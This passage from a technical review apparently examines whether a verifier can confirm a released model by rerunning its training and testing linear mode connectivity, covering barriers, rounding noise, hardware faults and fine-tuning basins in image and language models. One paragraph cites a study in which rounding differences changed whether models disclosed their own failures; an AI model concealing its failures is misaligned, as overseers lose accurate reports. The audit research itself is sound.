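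The formula is an approximation meant for models that are close together. Singh and colleagues use a toy loss with a single weight, (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)², to show how two minima produce a barrier. The minima are at −1 and 1, and the loss midway between them is 1. The curvature at both minima is 8 and the distance between them is 2, so the formula gives 4 × 8/8 = 4, which is four times too high. Singh and colleagues report that the formula's estimates for real networks were roughly right even though the copies were far apart. Interpolating takes little compute, though, so a verifier has no reason to rely on an estimate.

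### Confinement without a barrier

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) argue in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that even when the loss between two copies is flat, training doesn't move freely from one to the other, because the low-loss region is wider in some places than in others.

The loss ½g(y)x² describes a valley, where y is the position along the valley and x is the distance from its centre line. The loss is zero all along the centre line, but the walls are steeper and the valley is narrower where g(y) is larger. Training on small random batches keeps moving the weights off the centre line, and as they return, the walls also push them slightly toward the wider part of the valley. On average, this push is proportional to the amount of noise and to the relative change in steepness, g′(y)/g(y). Di Carlo and colleagues call it an entropic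 force, by analogy with physics.

To see whether real networks behave this way, they first connected separately trained image classifiers by curved paths. The loss stayed low along these paths, but its curvature rose between the endpoints. They then placed models partway along a path and continued training, while repeatedly moving the weights back onto the path. The models drifted toward the endpoints, in one case even though this slightly raised the loss. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, both of which add noise.

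They also repeated the branching experiment of Frankle and colleagues on ResNet-20. The loss barrier shrank quickly as the branching point moved later, while a bump in curvature persisted at later branching points. A ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100 gave a similar result. (Di Carlo and colleagues measured both effects as the highest value on the path divided by the lowest, so their numbers are not comparable with barriers in percentage points.)

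Honest runs can pass the interpolation test and still settle in separate parts of the same basin. A rise in curvature between the release and a rerun is not a sign of tampering, since honest reruns show it too. The rise might be worth recording and comparing with the values among the reruns, but no one has shown that edits change it.

### Optimizers, architectures and learning rates

The onsets in the table are specific to their training recipes. *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) varied the recipe one part at a time, mostly on handwritten digits, starting both copies from the same initialization. Its results show that changing the recipe can easily create or remove stability.

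The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, had the largest effect. In eight-layer networks with no nonlinear functions between layers, copies trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 had a test barrier of 0.06 percentage points. With Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, the barrier was 73.8 points at a learning rate of 0.001. In four-layer networks, Adam gave a barrier of 0.07 points at a learning rate of 0.001 and 47.7 points at 0.005. Most language models train with Adam or a close relative, so an onset measured with ordinary stochastic gradient descent can't be assumed to apply to them.

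Ten epochs of warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises gradually, cut the test barrier from 2.86 points to 0.23 in a network with one hidden layer trained by Adam at the higher rate. Since those epochs made up only 5% of training, Altıntaş and colleagues take this as a sign that connectivity depends on what happens early. Kwok and colleagues also found that longer warm-up and wider or shallower networks improve stability, but no combination they tried removed the instability close to initialization.

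Architecture also affected connectivity. Altıntaş and colleagues compared convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, with layers that use separate weights for each patch. Copies with separate weights stayed well connected, but copies with shared weights did not. Copies with a single attention layer stayed well connected only when the learning rate was very low. Barriers also grew as the images became harder to classify, after adjusting for the lower accuracy.

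The evidence on batch size is less consistent. Kwok and colleagues cite Altıntaş and colleagues as finding that larger batches increase stability, but the appendix of *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* lists batch size among the settings without a significant effect. In one comparison in the same paper, though, the barrier for a two-layer network trained with Adam fell from 1.30 points with batches of 1,024 to 0.11 points with batches of 30,000. Perhaps batch size matters mainly when other settings have already brought the network close to instability.

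Removing weights from a network can change when it becomes stable. Frankle and colleagues deleted the smallest weights after training, then retrained the rest from an early checkpoint. The pruned ResNet-50 became stable at epoch 5, rather than epoch 18 for the full network. The pruned ResNet-20 became stable at step 500 under the standard recipe, and from initialization with a lower learning rate or warm-up. When they deleted random weights instead, every network except LeNet stayed unstable at every branching point they tried. Singh and colleagues say that copies usually need to share about 10% of training. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but branching at 10% would have been too early for the full ResNet-50 and much later than necessary for VGG-16.

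### When the training data differ too

Honest reruns use the same examples in different orders. Hepburn and colleagues instead trained two copies of a network, from the same initial weights, on separate halves of a dataset. A verifier would face a similar case if a developer had trained on data other than what it disclosed.

In the first experiments, both halves had the same mix of classes and both copies saw the classes in the same order, so only the images differed. With batches of 32, this difference alone put a barrier between the copies of most of the deeper networks. Larger batches or lower learning rates often removed it. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, the loss barrier was 1.05 and mixing the copies lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points. With batches of 1,024, the barrier was zero and accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

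Hepburn and colleagues explain this with an earlier formula for the scale of the noise in training,

g = ε(N/B − 1)

where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. Half of CIFAR-10 is 25,000 images, so moving from batches of 32 to batches of 1,024 reduces N/B − 1 from about 780 to about 23, and the noise falls by a factor of more than 30. On their account, a difference in data acts like additional noise, and whatever dampens ordinary training noise dampens it as well.

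If that is right, a recipe with large batches and a low learning rate would make honest reruns more likely to connect, which would reduce false alarms in the release test. It would also make a model trained on the wrong data more likely to connect with those reruns, so the test would miss more dishonest releases.

How much the data matter also depends on the architecture. In a second set of experiments, one copy got 20% of the examples from half of the classes and 80% from the other half, and the other copy got the reverse. VGG-11 showed no barrier. For ResNet-10 on handwritten digits, at the lower of two learning rates, mixing copies trained on balanced halves lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points, while mixing copies trained on the skewed halves lowered it by 73 points. A developer who misreported the class balance in this way would pass the test with the first network and fail it with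 the second. These copies shared only their initial weights, and they might have stayed connected more often if they had branched after the stability onset.

Some of the results also show that test loss alone can be misleading. For a network with three hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 32, the test loss showed no barrier, but averaging the copies' weights lowered accuracy by 16 points. Hepburn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and becomes confidently wrong on new ones. Averaging the weights makes the network less confident, which lowers the test loss and can hide a barrier. They confirmed that this can happen by testing networks from different initializations, which should not be connected. The path between those networks had a clear barrier on the training data but only a flat stretch on the test data.

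With batches of 1,024, the same three-layer network had a loss barrier of 1.01, but mixing lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points. So the loss barrier was larger in the case where accuracy fell less. The paper measures some barriers from a dip in the path instead of from the endpoints, which can make them larger. In another experiment, the two copies were trained on satellite images of the same places in different bands of light. The loss barriers were close to zero, but mixing still lowered the paper's accuracy measure by up to 15 points. A verifier should therefore report both loss and accuracy, on the disclosed training data and on held-out data.

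Small choices in preparing the data also mattered. Simple networks without batch normalization stayed connected when Hepburn and colleagues centred the pixel values around zero, but not when they scaled them to the range 0 to 1. An honest developer could easily leave such a detail out of the published recipe.

### Finding a usable branching point

For most of these image classifiers, runs that share only an initialization do not end up in the same basin. If a developer publishes only the initial and final weights of a network like ResNet-50, the barriers between honest reruns will be as high as the error measure allows, so the verifier would learn nothing from a barrier between a rerun and the release. The developer also has to publish a checkpoint from after the stability onset, and the verifier has to measure that onset for each recipe because it varies so much between them.

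The direct way to find when reruns begin to share a basin is to train two from each of several published checkpoints and look for the earliest checkpoint whose reruns connect. With checkpoints at 5%, 10% and 20% of training, this takes 2 × (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80) = 5.3 times the compute of the original run. Chang and colleagues used 745 GPU-hours for each rerun of their billion-weight language model, and at that rate the search would take just under 4,000 GPU-hours. The test requires the reruns from the chosen checkpoint anyway, so those add no extra compute.

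Shapira saved compute by training one new copy from each branching point and comparing it with the original run. A verifier cannot take this shortcut, because the original run is the one in doubt. If the release is dishonest, comparing the new copy with it could make a stable checkpoint look unstable.

A verifier can save compute more safely by giving up early on checkpoints that don't work. The barrier between unstable copies of ResNet-20 appeared within 10 to 20 epochs, so a verifier could interpolate between each pair of reruns as they train and stop a pair once a clear barrier appears. This would occasionally discard a usable checkpoint. When Frankle and colleagues branched a pruned VGG-16 at step 1,000, a barrier rose at first and then fell back to zero by the end of training. Accepting a checkpoint because its reruns are still connected partway through is a more serious mistake, so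 the verifier should train the reruns from the chosen checkpoint to the end.

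## When numerical noise separates two runs

In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, the copies saw their training examples in different orders after they branched. A developer can remove that difference by publishing everything a rerun needs to see the same examples in the same order, with the same crops and flips. Only numerical noise would then separate an honest release from an honest rerun. If that noise were harmless, the verifier could start from the initial weights, which are easy to check, without trusting any later checkpoint.

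For typical image classifiers, the evidence suggests that a rounding difference in the first steps of training can send two otherwise identical runs into different basins.

### Where rounding differences come from

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms because small amounts can be lost at each step. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

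Every layer of a neural network computes long sums, and the order of addition depends on the hardware. As Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*, a GPU may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the pieces in a pattern specific to that chip, while a CPU adds from one end to the other. Chips can also compute a × b + c with a single combined instruction, which rounds once, or with a multiplication followed by an addition, which rounds twice, and compilers for different chips don't always make the same choice. Apple's GPUs also replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero by default, while NVIDIA's keep them.

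Publishing a seed may not fix the data order. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed, and that conventional data-loading software orders the batches differently when the number of parallel workers changes. A verifier with fewer GPUs than the developer could therefore follow the published recipe exactly and still train on different batches. Publishing the order itself would be safer.

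The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example of a sum whose result depends on the order of addition in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but not in the 32-bit format. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so 1.00012 rounds to 1. In the 32-bit format, they are about one eight-millionth apart.

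The immediate effects of numerical noise are small. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that the output of one operation in cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural network library, varied by 0.003%. Switching this variation off made training about 15% slower.

### How training amplifies them

Suppose that two copies of a network differ by a small vector δ. A step of gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient from each copy, where η is the learning rate. The two gradients differ by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, so after the step the difference is approximately

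δ_new ≈ (I − ηH)δ

In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the difference between the two runs by 1 − ηλ. The difference shrinks if λ is between 0 and 2/η. It grows if λ is negative, meaning the loss curves downward, or if λ is greater than 2/η, because each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

The toy loss from the previous section, (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)², shows how a tiny difference can separate two runs. It has minima at −1 and 1 and a hilltop at 0, where the curvature is −4. With a learning rate of 0.025, each step near the hilltop multiplies the difference between two copies by about 1.1. If one copy starts at 0.00000001 and the other at −0.00000001, they are halfway to opposite minima after about 190 steps and end at 1 and −1, with a barrier of 1 between them.

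If the copies instead start at 0.1 and 0.3, the gap is ten million times larger, but both copies roll down to the minimum at 1. The curvature there is 8, so each step multiplies the gap by 0.8 until it nearly vanishes. In this example, where the copies are on the hill matters far more than how far apart they are.

A real network has millions of directions, and the formula holds only while the copies are close together. If it held throughout training, the distance between them could grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues tracked distances and barriers while training ResNet-20 classifiers and found that neither grew exponentially. Starting differences of different sizes also produced nearly indistinguishable curves. They leave open what sets the rate of divergence.

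### A hundred runs for each source of noise

Summers and Dinneen compared rounding with other kinds of training noise. They trained a ResNet-14, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, reaching about 90% accuracy. For each source of noise, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that source. They controlled every source except rounding with its own seed. Rounding in cuDNN has no seed, so they let it vary only in the runs that tested it.

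| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Rounding alone made two runs disagree almost as often as new initial weights did. Varying all four sources at once gave a standard deviation of 0.26 points, but it would have been about 0.47 if the sources contributed independently. Any one source seems to be enough to spread the runs about as far as they can spread under this recipe.

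The one-bit experiment in the last row supports that reading. For each run, Summers and Dinneen picked one weight in the first layer at random and moved it to the next number the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 points after the first epoch and by 10.42 after the third. Both runs ended at about 90%. With a larger network on ImageNet, two runs disagreed on 20.6% of images after a one-bit change and on 20.7% when everything varied.

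This amplification requires at least one hidden layer. For a linear classifier, a one-bit change altered no test predictions in any run. The amplification was also weaker for simple networks and easy tasks. On handwritten digits, two runs disagreed on 0.30% of images after a one-bit change, compared with 0.56% when all sources varied.

Summers and Dinneen also trained networks identically for a set number of epochs before allowing any noise. When the noise began after 50 of the 500 epochs, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when it was present from the start, and the spread fell only gradually as the noise began later. They concluded that the beginning of training is not particularly sensitive.

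That does not necessarily conflict with the results of Frankle and colleagues, whose similar ResNet-20 became stable after 3% of training, because the two experiments measured different things. A standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points is 20 images out of 10,000, and two networks in the same basin can easily differ by that much. Summers and Dinneen did not interpolate between their networks, so the runs that diverged late may well have been linearly connected. In the release test, a later branching point can therefore remove the barriers between honest runs and still leave their accuracies almost as variable.

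### One change, then identical training

Kwok and colleagues did measure barriers, and they removed all noise except for a single change that they controlled. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to step t, copied it, and perturbed one copy:

θ′_t = θ_t + σε

Kwok and colleagues then trained both copies to the end with the same data order and augmentations and with deterministic arithmetic. Without a perturbation, the two copies finished identical, so any difference between perturbed runs came from the perturbation. The vector ε is about as large as the network's initial weights, so σ = 0.01 means a change of about 1% of that size. The direction of ε was either random or the gradient from an extra batch of training examples, a direction training might have taken anyway. The researchers measured the training loss at 11 points on the interpolation path and used the straight line between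 the endpoint losses as the baseline.

At initialization, a perturbation of 0.01% was enough to produce a large barrier. The team then applied the perturbation to fewer and fewer of the weights. Changing a single weight still produced a barrier, although that change is well below the noise that hardware causes.

Summers and Dinneen varied the rounding without measuring barriers. Kwok and colleagues did measure them, but for changes made deliberately rather than by rounding. Together, the results imply that two runs of a network like ResNet-20 would usually end up with a barrier between them if their hardware rounded differently, even with the same initial weights and data order. This strengthens the case against starting from initialization. A network that is stable from initialization, such as the small LeNet that Frankle and colleagues tested, would be an exception.

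The sensitivity fades quickly. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same perturbations 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125 of 25,000, the barriers were much smaller. The learning rate was still rising, since warm-up lasted for the first 2% of training. A higher learning rate normally makes runs less stable, so the smaller barriers must come from the state the network had reached. Halfway through training, only perturbations of 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier, a thousand times the 0.01% that was enough at the start.

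At initialization, random perturbations and perturbations along a training gradient both produced large barriers. Later in training, the networks tolerated random perturbations better than gradient perturbations of the same size. A network's tolerance for random noise is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to a deliberate change.

Permutation alignment often lowers the barrier between networks with separate initializations, but it didn't lower the barriers here. Kwok and colleagues can't rule out that a better method would find a suitable ordering of the neurons, but they think the copies more likely learned different functions. They also found that copies with higher barriers processed the same images less similarly inside the network. A verifier who branches too early probably can't fix the comparison by aligning the models afterwards.

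For these ResNets, the barrier also rose steeply with the distance between the two finished copies. Hepburn and colleagues found a weaker relationship, so a verifier would have to check it for each recipe before using distance as a substitute for interpolation.

### Settings that reduce the sensitivity

Kwok and colleagues found that the single recipe change that stabilized training most was replacing ResNet-20 with a wider, shallower ResNet-8 with a similar number of weights. Extending the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training helped less. Combining the two changes worked better than either alone, but did not make initialization a safe branching point. Using Adam made training less stable, as Altıntaş and colleagues also found.

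The paper contradicts itself about batch size. Its main text reports that batches four times larger improved stability, while its appendix reports that larger batches led to higher barriers. The comparison is also confounded, because the network with larger batches trained for 10,000 steps instead of 25,000. The main text and appendix are inconsistent about weight decay as well, so a verifier shouldn't rely on the paper for either setting.

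Summers and Dinneen tried Adam, different amounts of momentum, limits on gradient size and training runs of 50 to 2,000 epochs. None of these reduced the variation between runs without lowering accuracy. They started from initialization and measured the spread of the results. Flipping a single bit already brought that spread close to its maximum, so a moderate gain in stability might not have shown up.

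### Why a single perturbation gives a lower bound

In a real rerun, new rounding differences arise at every step. Kwok and colleagues argue that their experiment understates the effect of such noise. Write T(θ, ξ) for the network that training produces from weights θ under noise ξ, and let d be a measure of how different two networks are, such as the barrier between them. If ξ and ξ′ are independent draws of the noise, their claim is that, on average (E),

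E[d(T(θ, ξ), T(θ + ε, ξ′))] ≥ E[d(T(θ, ξ), T(θ + ε, ξ))]

The right-hand side describes their experiment, in which the copies share all their noise and differ only by the perturbation ε. On the left-hand side, the noise differs too. When two nearby copies share their noise, it moves them in nearly the same way, so they separate only if training amplifies the original difference. Independent noise adds a new difference at every step, and training can amplify each of those as well. If one tiny difference is enough to create a barrier, adding more at every step should be at least as bad.

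The paper states this inequality without proof, and it doesn't hold for every random process. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two basins a run enters, and the perturbation swaps the meanings of heads and tails. Two runs that share a toss would then always end up in different basins, while two runs with separate tosses would do so only half the time.

Neural network training is unlikely to work like that. Kwok and colleagues checked the claim on real networks. They scaled the perturbation to match the noise in a single training step and compared the resulting barriers with those from Frankle and colleagues' procedure, where the noise differs at every step after the branching point. The single perturbation gave lower barriers, as the inequality predicts.

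If one small perturbation at a checkpoint leads to a barrier, honest reruns from that checkpoint will probably have barriers between them too, but they may have barriers even if it doesn't. So the sharp improvement by 0.5% of training doesn't show that 0.5% is a safe branching point. The ResNet-20 that Frankle and colleagues trained became stable to different data orders only after 3% of training. Reruns that differ only in rounding would presumably need between 0.5% and 3%.

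### Larger models

The recent evidence from large models concerns drift in their weights and behaviour, which does not show whether a barrier has formed. Chang and colleagues found that same-seed reruns behaved almost as differently as runs with new seeds. They also trained language models that shared only the data order with another run. The jailbreaks that worked on these models were no more alike than for models that shared neither the data order nor the initial weights.

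Rounding can also change the outcome of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes runs that had the same objective and differed only in how their computations were grouped and ordered, so their gradients would have been identical in exact arithmetic. Small rounding differences could grow into large differences in behaviour, including whether the models disclosed their own failures. Switching to another type of GPU could change the text a model generated as early as the first training step.

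Fixing the data order offers less protection in reinforcement learning, because the model generates part of its own training data. If a rounding difference changes one word of an answer, the model learns from a different answer. Branching later may not solve this either. In another experiment from the same paper, runs restarted from an identical state at step 150, with the same data order, and differed only in the random sampling of later answers. The resulting models still reported their failures differently.

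Hardware faults can also cause small errors, since a faulty chip can occasionally return a wrong result without warning. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with 15 healthy ones. Their software fixed the order of every operation, and the healthy machines all produced identical results. On the faulty machines, the error in the gradient at any one step was at most about 5% of the gradient's length, and below 2% on most of them. During pre-training, the faulty machines' loss stayed close to that of the healthy machines, but their weights drifted away from the healthy machines' weights.

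Ma and colleagues interpret the drift as a sign that the models converged to different optima. The distance alone can't establish that, since linearly connected networks can also be far apart. Altenbernd (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into the training of language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults caused a brief spike in the loss, and others a lasting divergence in the weights.

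Such faults are common enough to matter for an audit. Ma and colleagues cite a Google estimate that one occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. An honest developer's run may therefore contain errors that no rerun will reproduce, even if both sides control their rounding perfectly.

### Less noise or a later start

Reducing the noise without eliminating it would do little to keep a rerun from initialization close to the original run. Switching from bfloat16 to the 32-bit format makes rounding errors tens of thousands of times smaller, but Summers and Dinneen separated runs with one-bit changes, the smallest possible in the 32-bit format. The arithmetic therefore has to match exactly. Donaghy and colleagues achieved this for a model with 1.6 billion weights by fixing the order of every sum on all the hardware they supported. A developer has to arrange this before training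 begins.

Branching from a later checkpoint lets the verifier use different hardware and tolerate some variation in the recipe, at least for ordinary training on fixed data, but the verifier has to trust the checkpoint. Besides the saved weights, the verifier needs Adam's running averages of past gradients and the position in the learning rate schedule. The runs that restarted at step 150 in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* restored all of this, along with the state of the random number generator. If a developer publishes only the weights of an intermediate checkpoint, the verifier has to reconstruct the rest, which could introduce an error much larger than any rounding difference.

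## Evidence from pre-trained and language models

Most language models are trained in two stages before release. Pre-training teaches a network to predict text from a very large collection, and fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. If a developer also publishes the pre-trained model, a verifier can use that model as the branching point for checking the fine-tuning. Honest fine-tuning runs from the same pre-trained model generally share a basin for image classifiers, but not always for language models. One would expect them to share one in both cases, because the pre-trained model comes much later in training than the stability onsets of the image classifiers. For pre-training itself, the largest models with published barriers were not trained from a shared checkpoint.

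### Fine-tuning image classifiers

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang found in 2020 that image classifiers were linearly connected if they came from the same pre-trained network. Classifiers trained from scratch had barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights (recounted in Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*).

Kwok and colleagues later measured how much disturbance such runs can tolerate. They pre-trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then repeated their perturbation experiment while fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10. After 57 or more epochs of pre-training, the barrier was 0.00 for changes between 0.001% and 1% of the initial weight scale, even when they were made at the start of fine-tuning. In the earlier experiment, a change of 0.01% at initialization had been enough to separate copies of a ResNet-20. However, when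 fine-tuning started from a checkpoint 0.24% of the way through pre-training, the barriers were closer to those of training from scratch.

The copies still ended up about 40 units apart in weight space, and making the initial change a thousand times larger added only about one unit to that distance.

### Text classifiers in separate basins

Juneja and colleagues tested whether the same holds for text. They started from BERT, an early transformer with about 110 million weights, and compared many fine-tuned versions of it on three tasks:

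- MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another (100 models, which another team had trained).
- QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates (100 models).
- CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical (48 models).

Within each task, the models differed only in their random seed. For MNLI and QQP, the seed set the data order and the starting weights of a new output layer. For CoLA it set only the data order.

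The team interpolated between every pair of models, measuring the loss of 11 mixtures on 512 examples. They then summarized each path with a new measure, the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the path:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max B_line(θ_β, θ_γ), over all β and γ between 0 and 1

Here θ_β and θ_γ are two mixtures on the path between θ₁ and θ₂. Suppose the losses at α = 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 are 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. No mixture has a higher loss than the endpoints, so the ordinary barrier is zero. But between α = ¼ and α = ¾ the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.48 and falls again, so the convexity gap is 0.08. The convexity gap detects this kind of rise between two mixtures, which both formulas for the ordinary barrier can miss.

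The convexity gap is used with a stricter definition of a basin, which covers every mixture of any number of models. In an ε-convex basin, the loss of any such mixture exceeds the correspondingly weighted average of the individual losses by at most ε. The convexity gap between any two models in the basin is therefore also at most ε. Small gaps between pairs don't guarantee an ε-convex basin, because three well-connected models can still surround a region of higher loss. Juneja and colleagues saw such regions when they plotted the loss on planes through three models, including three from the same basin.

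Grouping the models by convexity gap produced two clusters on each task. Models in the same cluster were well connected, while models in different clusters tended to have barriers between them. The MNLI models split into clusters of 88 and 12. On CoLA, one of the 48 models accounted for all the substantial gaps.

The team compared the clusters on the usual validation data and on test sets designed to expose shortcuts. F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) are scores with a maximum of 1.

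| Test data | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI validation | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS (word overlap) | Accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP validation | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA validation | MCC | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, sentences from new sources | MCC | 0.537 | 0.576 |

HANS contains pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", where the second sentence has the same content words as the first but doesn't follow from it. These scores cover only pairs of this kind, so a model that predicts entailment whenever the words overlap would score 0%. The 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster scored close to 0%. The larger cluster scored 30%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

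The models in the smaller cluster, however, tended to do better on another part of HANS, which tests whether a model wrongly accepts any phrase that forms a grammatical unit of the first sentence. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster had learned to use sentence structure, including shortcuts based on it, while the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

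This interpretation fits MNLI much better than QQP. PAWS-QQP also tests sensitivity to word order, but the two QQP clusters differ by only 0.012 on it. Their validation F1 differs by 0.007, which is seven standard deviations because scores within the larger cluster varied so little. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS-QQP may not capture what separates these clusters. They also formed and scored the clusters using the same validation data, which could exaggerate the difference in validation scores.

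Differences in neuron order don't explain the split. The best match found between the neurons of different runs left every neuron where it was. More training doesn't remove the split either. As fine-tuning on QQP continued, some models near the boundary drifted toward the larger cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster moved further into it.

Training the new output layer on its own before fine-tuning the whole network greatly reduced the convexity gaps on MNLI. This presumably gives different runs nearly the same output layer, because finding the best one for a frozen network is a convex problem. Many chat models keep the output layer from pre-training, so they don't have this source of variation. But the CoLA models also started from a shared output layer, and one of them still ended up apart from the rest.

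### How a split affects the release test

If honest fine-tuning runs can end up in either of two basins, a barrier between a release and a single rerun is weak evidence of an edit. With the proportions from MNLI, two honest runs fall in different clusters 21% of the time, so a verifier who made one rerun and treated any barrier as a warning could accuse about one honest developer in five.

More reruns help, but a few may not reveal both basins. Five reruns all land in the larger MNLI cluster 53% of the time, and nineteen do so 9% of the time. Nineteen reruns would miss a basin as rare as the one on CoLA about two times in three. An honest release from a basin that no rerun reached would look like a tampered model. Flagging the release only when it is the model furthest from the rest still limits false alarms to one in n + 1, where n is the number of reruns, because an honest release is no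 more likely than a rerun to land in the rare basin.

A split also makes edits easier to miss. If the reruns occupy both basins, large barriers separate some of the honest models from each other. An edited model with a barrier to every rerun could then pass, as long as its barriers were no higher than those between the two basins.

One could deal with this by recording only each model's smallest barrier to any other model. An honest release in either basin should have a low value if at least one rerun landed there too, while a model outside both basins would have a high value. This method needs enough reruns for more than one to land in the rarer basin, and nobody seems to have tried it.

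For fine-tuning, enough reruns may be feasible. Juneja and colleagues used about 500 GPU-hours on the 100 QQP models and another 114 on each full set of interpolations. At that rate, nineteen reruns would take about 95 GPU-hours, plus a few more for interpolation. Nineteen full reruns of the billion-weight model that Chang and colleagues retrained would take about 14,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning a modern language model takes more compute than fine-tuning BERT, but usually far less than pre-training the same model.

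The choice of evaluation data also matters. The barriers between the MNLI clusters appeared on ordinary validation data, and the convexity gap on the training data was strongly related to HANS accuracy. But the loss on HANS did not rise along the same paths. A verifier who evaluated the interpolated models only on HANS, expecting a specialized test set to be more sensitive, would have missed the barrier between the clusters.

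### Longer pre-training

Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but had more pre-training and slightly different settings. These models did better on HANS and did not form clear clusters, but the gaps between them were about as large as those between BERT models. Longer pre-training may therefore have removed the clusters without removing the barriers, rather than leaving only one basin for fine-tuning to reach.

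Kwok and colleagues tested the effect of pre-training length more directly, using MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with published checkpoints from every 20,000 steps of pre-training. They fine-tuned each of the checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps on five language tasks, again perturbing one of two copies.

At every checkpoint, perturbing earlier in fine-tuning led to higher barriers, but longer pre-training did not consistently lower them. On QNLI and RTE, two of the tasks, which both involve judging whether one text supports another, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. On QNLI, this checkpoint also had the best accuracy after fine-tuning, at 91%, compared with 89% and 84% for the earlier ones. So a verifier can't assume that a better pre-trained model makes a more reliable branching point.

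Kwok and colleagues suggest that the final checkpoint was fragile because it had overfitted its pre-training data. Their evidence is that it had the lowest QNLI accuracy of the three checkpoints before fine-tuning. This evidence is weak because the models had not yet learned the task, and all three scored between 44% and 54%, about what guessing would give with two possible answers.

Vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture for images, gave a similar result, so the effect isn't limited to language. One that had gone through an extra round of fine-tuning before the experiment had barriers about ten times as high as those of the same design without the extra round.

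The largest language model in these experiments was OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights and open checkpoints. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints saved after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Each was fine-tuned for 5,000 steps on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Larger and earlier perturbations again raised the barriers, and longer pre-training sometimes did too.

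Pre-trained networks were still orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. But as before, a single perturbation probably understates the barriers between real reruns, so these experiments don't show how high the barriers would be between fine-tuning runs with different data orders.

### Weight distance in language models

Kwok and colleagues found that weight distance was closely related to barriers in small image classifiers, but they found little or no correlation in their fine-tuned language models. This suggests that a verifier cannot rely on weight distance as a more convenient substitute for interpolation when testing language models.

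Juneja and colleagues found that grouping the BERT models by the distance between their weights produced clusters as distinct as grouping by convexity gap, and that these clusters predicted HANS accuracy well. Grouping by the ordinary barrier did worse, with a correlation of −0.49 between cluster position and accuracy.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. Juneja and colleagues compared ordinary runs with different seeds, while Kwok and colleagues compared runs with perturbations of various sizes. The two teams also used different tasks and measures of the path. Distance is easy to compute, so a verifier may as well report it alongside the barriers and compare it with the distances among the reruns.

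### Billion-weight models with separate histories

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) measures barriers between the largest language models so far, with up to about 7 billion weights. The models in each pair had the same design but were trained independently, so the results show what the verifier would see if a release were unrelated to the published checkpoint. They don't test whether honest reruns from a shared checkpoint connect.

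The paper measures the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using the mean of the endpoints as the baseline:

| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 5.91 | 0.19 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

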